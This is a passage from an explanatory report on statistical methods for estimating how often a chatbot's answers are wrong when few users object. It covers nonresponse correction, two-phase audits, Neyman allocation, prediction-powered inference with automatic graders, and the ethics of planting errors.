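| 5 (highest) | 22.5% |

Songs in the top category were 16 times as likely to have a rating as songs in the bottom one, partly because LaunchCast played people more of what they liked. They may never have heard many of the songs they would have disliked. Chatbot users do see the answers they don't rate, so the figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

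Ratings of random songs from 400 people were enough to estimate these rates for a much larger group. Using the estimates to help predict how other users would rate random songs cut the average error from 1.21 points to 0.71. The researchers also tried starting with the measured rates and letting the model adjust them to fit the ordinary ratings. This helped much less, because the model drifted to a solution in which almost every missing rating was a 2. As in the Cisco simulation, the ordinary ratings couldn't determine the response rates.

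A chatbot company could do something similar by asking users to rate randomly chosen answers. If 64% of those ratings were positive, compared with 26% of the ratings users volunteered, the formula gives a *k* of about 5. The company could then use that value to correct its much larger collection of ordinary ratings, as long as users' habits stayed the same. This method is limited because people can decline to answer. Marlin and colleagues chose the songs at random, but the listeners had volunteered by clicking a link. Users would also still give a wrong answer a thumbs-up if they didn't notice the error.

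### Changing who responds without changing the answers

Economists often correct for missing data by studying what makes people respond. Their standard example is women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have jobs. Women who would earn little compared with what their time is worth at home may choose not to take a job, so the wages of employed women don't show what the others would earn. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that analysts can estimate and remove the resulting bias under certain conditions.

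The method has one equation for the outcome and another for whether it is observed. Each includes influences that the data don't record, and the bias arises when these are correlated. If they follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then for groups that have the same true average but different chances of responding:

average among people who respond = true average + *c* × λ

Here λ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff for responding, divided by the probability of responding. It is close to zero when nearly everyone responds, about 0.8 when half do, and about 2.7 when only 1% do. The number *c* measures how strongly the hidden influences are related. Analysts calculate λ from the response rates and estimate *c* by comparing groups with different values of λ.

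That comparison requires something that affects whether people respond but not what they would say. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives randomly assigned payments for answering a survey as an example. After an answer appears, a chatbot company could show a larger rating button to a random half of its users. Both halves would have received equally good answers, so if their average ratings differed by more than chance would explain, that would show that the people who respond aren't typical.

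Working out the true average is harder. Suppose 1% of users respond to the small button and give an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, while 2% respond to the large one and give 3.1. The values of λ are 2.67 and 2.42, so *c* is about −0.41 and the estimated average for all users is 4.1. If the difference had been 0.05 instead of 0.1, the estimate would have been 3.5. The method multiplies any error in the measured difference by about 11, and it assumes that the bell curve holds for the 98% of users who gave no rating.

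Manski's bounds work with the same experiment and don't require the bell curve. Each random group gives its own range, and the true rate must lie where the ranges overlap. If a company persuades 60% of one group to respond and 20% of their ratings are bad, that group's range is 12% to 52%, which is useful on its own. Two groups with response rates of 1% and 2% would still leave almost any rate from 0% to 100% possible.

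In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) had a rare opportunity to check such methods against the truth. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned them chances, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The agency also held employment and earnings records for everyone it invited, so the researchers could compare people who answered with people who didn't.

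The incentive raised participation from 45.7% to nearly 52%, but it made the sample less representative. The people it attracted differed more from those who stayed out than the people who would have answered anyway did. Weighting by recorded characteristics helped little. Several methods that allow for hidden differences gave either very wide ranges or wrong answers, including some based on assumptions that had seemed weak.

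The researchers think this happened because two kinds of people didn't respond. Some saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. Both groups differed from the people who took part, but in opposite directions. A new model that used the timing of reminder emails as well as the incentives to distinguish between the two groups gave narrower and more accurate results.

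Chatbot users are probably divided in a similar way. Some see the rating buttons and ignore them, while others copy the answer and leave without noticing the buttons. Larger buttons would mainly reach the users who hadn't noticed them, and a reward would mainly persuade those who had ignored them. If the two groups differ in how satisfied they are, testing larger buttons and testing rewards could suggest opposite corrections, and a company that ran only one test could adjust its estimate in the wrong direction.

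### Repeat reports of the same fault

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to use reports alone to estimate how often people report problems. They studied New York's 311 line, where residents report things like fallen trees and potholes. A neighborhood that sends in few reports may have few problems or residents who seldom call. The researchers proved that it is impossible to tell which if the city records only one report per problem.

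But several people often report the same fallen tree. The first report shows that the problem exists. The later ones show how quickly people report a problem of that kind:

reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ total time between the first reports and the inspections

For example, suppose 100 fallen trees each wait ten days for an inspection after the first report, and residents send in another 50 reports during that time. That is 50 reports over 1,000 tree-days, or one report per tree every 20 days. If people reported at the same rate before the first report, a tree would wait 20 days for it on average. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers use repeat sightings to estimate how many species they haven't seen.

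The researchers applied a more detailed version of the method to 223,416 requests about street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was typically first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. They then checked the method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which struck on August 4, 2020, so they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the average actual delays. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing kinds of problem than at predicting a particular case.

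The method works only if people report independently, many of them can see the problem, and the city records which reports concern the same problem. Bed bugs in an apartment don't qualify, because few people outside the household see them. Even for trees, the model had to treat about 66% of incidents as unable to draw a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or officials had marked the site. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for software bugs.

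### One wrong answer and many users

An AI company could try the same method when many users receive the same wrong answer, counting users instead of days. Suppose 50 wrong answers each went to 100 people and drew at least one objection. After their first objections, these answers went out another 2,900 times in total and drew 29 more objections, a hit rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 100 people who receive a wrong answer stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The 50 answers are therefore about 63% of the wrong answers of this kind. There should be about 79 in all, including 29 that nobody has disputed.

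This would be more than the pool can reveal when every answer is unique. But unlike an inspector's visit, which proves that a tree has fallen, an objection doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because users also object to correct answers. The company would have to check which disputed answers were wrong before using them to estimate the hit rate, though that would still be much less work than checking every answer.

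The company would also have to find errors that many people received. Chatbots rarely repeat an answer word for word, so it would have to match answers by the mistake they contain. This should be easiest for a store's assistant that keeps giving the wrong deadline for returns, or a coding assistant that keeps recommending a function that no longer exists. It wouldn't work for advice about someone's relationship, where a mistake is specific to that person's situation. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted feedback from real conversations, they judged that slightly less than half would apply to anyone who asked the same question.

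The hardest problem is that some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose the assistant made another 79 errors that users almost never recognise. These would draw no objections, so the estimated hit rate would still be 1%, and the company would conclude that it had 79 wrong answers instead of 158. Sorting errors by subject would help only if the unrecognisable ones were concentrated in subjects where users sometimes caught them. The method also needs at least one objection to start, and errors that many websites repeat may never draw one.

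## Sampling the conversations where nobody objected

A company can find errors that users never report by checking a random sample of silent conversations. This is a form of *active sampling*, in which the company selects conversations with known probabilities instead of waiting for users to object. In an *audit*, someone other than the user checks whether an answer is correct. This costs far more than counting objections, but the results don't depend on why users stayed silent.

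### Two-phase sampling

The US Census Bureau statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed the method in 1946 for postal surveys. Surveyors post a questionnaire to a sample of people, then send interviewers to a random subsample of those who don't reply (*Sample survey theory and methods*). The American Community Survey has used this method, and so did Canada when it replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey. *Two-phase sampling in estimation of population mean in the presence of non-response* (Chaudhary, Prajapati and Singh, 2014) credits Jerzy Neyman with the general idea of *two-phase sampling*, which he published in 1938.

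For a chatbot, users supply the first phase for free by objecting. The company then audits a random sample of the silent conversations, and a random sample of the disputed ones, because some objections are mistaken. Suppose it has a million conversations with one answer each:

| | Disputed | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Audited | 500 | 500 |
| Found wrong in the audit | 150 (30%) | 20 (4%) |
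| Estimated wrong answers in the whole group | 6,000 | 39,200 |

About 45,200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 4.5%. Disputed answers are much more likely to be wrong than undisputed ones, but undisputed answers are so much more common that they account for 87% of the errors.

The audit also provides two rates that a log of objections can't. Users disputed 6,000 of the 45,200 wrong answers, a hit rate of 13%, and 14,000 of the 954,800 correct answers, a false objection rate of 1.5%.

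Hansen and Hurwitz had to assume that nearly everyone would talk to the interviewer. Audits come closer to meeting this condition, because auditors can sample stored conversations without needing anyone to respond. But auditors can't judge every answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 110 repaired answers to difficult questions, the checkers set 16 aside as unfamiliar. If auditors couldn't judge 15% of the answers nobody objected to and found 4% of the rest wrong, the true error rate among all those answers could be anywhere from 3.4% to 18.4%. Leaving out the hard cases would probably make the chatbot look more accurate than it is.

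### Dividing the audits

Auditing 500 conversations from each group is wasteful if the company mainly wants the overall error rate. The variance of that estimate, which measures how much it would change from one random sample to another, is:

variance = sum of *W*² × *S*² ÷ *n* over both groups

Here *W* is the group's share of all conversations, *n* is the number audited, and *S*² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group's answers that are wrong. The silent group contributes 0.98² × 0.0384 ÷ 500, or about 0.00007, and the disputed group contributes less than 1/400 as much. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of their sum, or about 1.7 percentage points.

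One more audit in a group reduces that group's term by about *W*²*S*² ÷ *n*². The company gains by moving audits to the group with the larger reduction until the two reductions are equal, which happens when *n* is proportional to *W* × *S*. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after a 1934 paper by Neyman, although Tchuprow had derived it about ten years earlier.

In the example, *W* × *S* is 0.98 × 0.196 = 0.192 for silent conversations and 0.02 × 0.458 = 0.009 for disputed ones, so about 95% of the audits should go to silent conversations. Auditing 950 silent and 50 disputed conversations lowers the margin of error to about 1.25 points. An even split would need about 1,800 audits to reach the same margin.

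The exact split matters little as long as the company doesn't assign too many audits to small groups. Dividing the audits in proportion to the number of conversations (980 and 20) gives a margin of 1.27 points. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found the same pattern when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a difficult multiple-choice test, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 points when each group got the same number of checks, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. The models they tested were often overconfident, but that didn't bias the estimates, because the researchers used confidence only to sort the answers.

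Objections add very little to the precision of the overall estimate. If the company ignored them and audited 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole million, the margin would be 1.29 points.

Other questions need different splits. To estimate the hit rate as precisely as possible, the company should audit about 240 disputed and 760 silent conversations, because it needs a good count of the errors in both groups. To compare subjects, it should audit enough answers in each one. The assistant that was wrong in 4% of its coding answers and 12% of its medication answers drew four times as many objections about coding as about medication. Auditing 500 random answers in each subject would estimate the gap in error rates at about 8 points, with a margin of 3.3, and so show that the medication answers were wrong more often.

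### Combining experts with an automatic grader

Companies can have a language model grade every conversation, but its grades aren't reliable enough to use alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested automatic graders on machine translations that people had already scored. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from one grader's scores were very narrow and contained the true value only about 30% of the time.

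*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human audit to correct the grader's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula. If a verdict is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, then:

estimate = average grader verdict on all conversations + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on the audited ones

Suppose no user objected to a set of answers, and the grader flags 7% of them as wrong. Experts audit 950 of these answers and find 38 wrong (4%), while the grader flags 76 (8%). The grader's rate is 4 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 7% − 4% = 3%. This is lower than the experts' 4% because the audited sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged answers than the full set.

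The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is bad, as long as the audited conversations are a random sample of the ones the company wants to know about and nobody trained the grader on them. A company that audited only disputed conversations would break the first condition, because it would be correcting the grader for the wrong group.

A bad grader can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose 30 of the 76 answers that the grader flagged were really wrong. The other 46 are false alarms, more than the total number of errors, and the margin of error grows from 1.25 points with experts alone to 1.5. A refined version of the method avoids this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight:

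weight = covariance of expert and grader verdicts ÷ variance of grader verdicts

In the example the weight is about 0.39, the estimate becomes 3.6%, and the margin falls to 1.05 points. If the grader were useless, the weight would be zero and only the experts' verdicts would count. In practice the company has to estimate the weight from its own audit, which adds some uncertainty when the audit is small.

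### How much expert work a grader saves

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific problems, where it reduced the number of human labels needed to detect an effect by 15% to 60%. For example, astronomers would have needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

The share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the expert's and the grader's verdicts, provided the company has many more graded conversations than audited ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the company saves a quarter of the labels, and with 0.7 it saves about half. In the chatbot example, the correlation is 0.53, so the company saves 28%.

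Model predictions tend to save only a modest share of the human labels needed to evaluate AI systems. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons, compared with about 50% for guessing. If the first and second answers won equally often, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and would save only 13% of the human labels.

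In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Companies with the most advanced models are likely to face this limit, because they have no better model to use as the grader. The reduction in the paper's experiments was even smaller.

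Choi and colleagues studied a different correction, which estimates how often the grader accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then uses both rates to estimate the model's accuracy. This is the same calculation used earlier to get the error rate from the hit rate and the false objection rate, with the grader in place of the users. They had eight models grade one another on two tests. Using the grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on the first test and in none on the second, even though they didn't count the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate it.

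A grader that is right most of the time can still increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a grader that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well without identifying any errors.

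The grader may also miss the same faults as the chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a repaired answer and one that was still faulty. It chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could fix the fault itself, but in only 72.2% of those where it had needed a user's objection to fix it.

### Auditing where the grader is unsure

An expert's time is better spent on answers that the grader finds hard to judge than on those it almost certainly gets right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to concentrate audits on the hard cases without biasing the result. The company gives each conversation its own probability of an audit, draws the audits at random, and averages the following quantity over all conversations:

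grader verdict + (expert verdict − grader verdict) ÷ audit probability

The second part applies only to audited conversations. This is inverse probability weighting again, but the company sets the probabilities itself instead of guessing how likely users are to respond.

Ideally, the probability of auditing a conversation is proportional to the size of the grader's expected error on it. Nobody knows this exactly, so Zrnic and Candès use the grader's own uncertainty or train a second model to predict the grader's mistakes. If the grader is confident and wrong, the conversation is very unlikely to be audited, and if it is audited, it gets a very large weight. To prevent this, they mix the targeted probabilities with an equal chance for every conversation. When half of the budget goes to equal chances, no audit counts more than twice as much as it would in an ordinary random sample. Users and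 graders both tend to miss convincing errors, so a company has good reason to keep half of its audit budget for equal chances.

One test estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. Choosing whom to ask in this way took 70% to 85% fewer answers than random sampling without predictions, and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference. On census data, it took over 60% fewer than prediction-powered inference. With a model trained on only ten examples, targeting people could do worse than choosing them at random, but retraining the model as answers came in fixed this.

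A related method suits a chatbot with a constant stream of conversations. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use language models to decide which cases people should check, while giving every case at least a small chance of being checked. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the language models are. Its confidence intervals remain valid however often someone looks at the results. Ordinary intervals can mislead someone who checks every day and stops when the result looks good, because they will sometimes stop on a fluke. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method.

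### Why graders need checking on silent conversations

Errors that users notice are probably easier for graders to notice too. A grader tested on disputed conversations, which are a tempting source of examples because so many contain errors, may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in conversations where nobody objected. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the errors that users dispute but only 40% of those they miss, and wrongly flags 3% of correct answers. If 4% of undisputed answers are wrong, the grader will flag 4.5% of all undisputed answers. A company that assumed the grader caught 80% of all errors would calculate an error rate of 1.9%, less than half the true rate.

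The same problem arises when a company replaces its model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can depend on what it grades, so a company can't assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known. A company that updates its chatbot every few months would need to repeat at least part of the audit after each update.

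### Asking users instead

A company can also ask randomly chosen users how an answer worked out. This can reveal things an auditor can't see, such as whether the advice suited their situation or whether they gave up and went elsewhere. However, these surveys measure satisfaction more than correctness.

Online shops face a similar problem, because people who write reviews without being asked often loved or hated what they bought. Hülya Karaman's 2021 research found that asking customers for reviews made the reviews less extreme and more representative. Asking random chatbot users for ratings may likewise bring in more responses from people with ordinary experiences.

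However, most people may ignore the question. If a company asks 10,000 random users, 500 answer, and 50 of those are dissatisfied, the dissatisfied share of all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. Hansen and Hurwitz's method would require following up with a random subsample of the 9,500 who didn't answer and getting responses from nearly all of them.

Statistical correction can't replace that second attempt. When Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's opinions affected whether they replied, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of trials, even with a language model's prediction of each person's answer.

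Even if everyone replied, users couldn't report errors they didn't recognise. Suppose 4% of the answers that drew no objection are wrong. When asked whether the answer was correct, users recognise a fifth of the wrong ones and doubt 3% of the correct ones. They would then report 3.7% of the answers as wrong, close to the true 4%. But 78% of those reports would concern correct answers, and the company would still be unaware of most of the errors.

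Asking the question may also change what people do. Someone asked "Was this answer correct?" may check the answer for the first time, or begin to distrust a correct one. This could be good for the user, but the company would then be measuring how well people catch errors after a reminder rather than the hit rate in normal use. The company could estimate the effect by showing the question to a random half of users and comparing how often each half objects later in the same conversation.

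Users can report whether the code ran or the shop accepted the return, even if they can't judge the explanation that came with the answer. Asking them later can also help, because people whom a medical assistant wrongly reassured may know more after a month than when they closed the chat. Some will have stopped using the product by then, so the company would have to contact them another way.

### Planting errors

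The most direct way to measure the hit rate would be to put known errors into a chatbot's answers and count how many users object to. Researchers do this with volunteers and explain the errors afterwards. Doing so is hard to justify with real users, who rely on the answers and haven't agreed to be misled.

The errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted in stored answers show why planting errors in live answers would be dangerous. One example removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A company could limit itself to harmless mistakes, such as a wrong date in a trivia answer, but it would then learn only how often people object to mistakes of that kind. Keeping the experiment secret would be worse than telling users about it afterwards, although telling them would make them more watchful.

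Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model insert errors into answers, then checked a sample by hand. The inserted error had made the answer wrong in 92% of the difficult technical requests but only 59% of the creative writing requests. The planted errors also seem to have been easier to spot, since a model working without help fixed more of them than of the faults real users had complained about.

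Simulated users avoid the ethical problem, but they object to wrong answers much more readily than real people do, so they are a poor substitute for users who stay silent.

Planted errors are easier to defend when they are used to check auditors, because auditors can agree to them in advance. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) notes that people who label data with AI help may put in little effort, and that their employer often can't tell. An auditor who just accepts the AI's judgment adds nothing to the automatic grader. If auditors catch 80% of the planted errors and never reject correct answers, a measured error rate of 4% probably means a true rate of about 5%. This adjustment works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

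### Cost, privacy and experts

Automatic grading can be cheap. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) gives prices for a product that turns questions into database queries. Grading 1,000 questions cost about $0.10 with a small model on a rented processor and $30 with Opus, a much larger model. At those prices, grading 980,000 silent conversations would cost between $98 and $29,400, though long conversations would cost more.

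Suppose an expert audit costs $25 per conversation, so 950 audits cost $23,750. Having the expensive model grade every conversation would cost more than the audits themselves. But the company could grade a random 20,000 conversations for $600 and keep about 95% of the benefit. With the grader from the earlier example, this would save around 260 audits, or $6,500.

Finding the right experts may be harder than paying them. A random sample of 950 conversations could include a question about Peruvian tax, a drug interaction and a bug in an obscure programming language. Each needs a different specialist, who might review only one or two conversations. A company could audit one subject at a time, but it wouldn't know the overall error rate until it had covered them all. No expert could settle some questions from a transcript, such as whether someone should leave their partner.

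Audits also require someone to read conversations that users may regard as private. Anthropic's practice of showing researchers only totals protects users but prevents this kind of expert check. Asking users for permission brings selection back, because people who discuss an illness or a legal problem may be more likely to refuse. Removing names and other details helps, but can also remove information the auditor needs. A dose that is safe for most adults may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and the auditor can't recognize that danger if the software has deleted the diagnosis.

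A company that asks permission should therefore record who refuses, and on which subjects, so it can at least report how much of its traffic the audit doesn't cover.

### What objections still add

Objections are much better than random audits at finding rare errors. Suppose a particular mistake affects ten of the million conversations. An audit of 950 silent conversations has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. If each of the ten users has a 13% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one does is about 75%.

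Someone still has to find that objection among the other 20,000. A language model could sort them for between $2 and $600 at the grading prices above. This is easier than sorting silent conversations because the user has often pointed out what is wrong. Experts also find more errors in the same amount of time when they read disputed conversations. In the example, they find about 30 errors by auditing 100 disputed answers, compared with four by auditing 100 silent ones.

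One objection can also help the company find conversations with the same error where nobody objected. If a customer complains that a shop's AI assistant gave the wrong deadline for returns, the company can search its log for everyone else who asked about returns, correct the answer and warn those who received the wrong one. Because the search is meant to find the people affected, it doesn't need to be random.

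Counting errors found this way as if they came from the random audit would distort the estimate of the overall error rate. A company that searches hard for mistakes about returns will find many, and including them would make its chatbot appear to be getting worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI assumes that researchers choose cases without regard to earlier feedback. A company can use objections to guide its audits and still get a valid estimate, but only if it selects cases at random, gives every conversation some chance of selection and records each one's chance.
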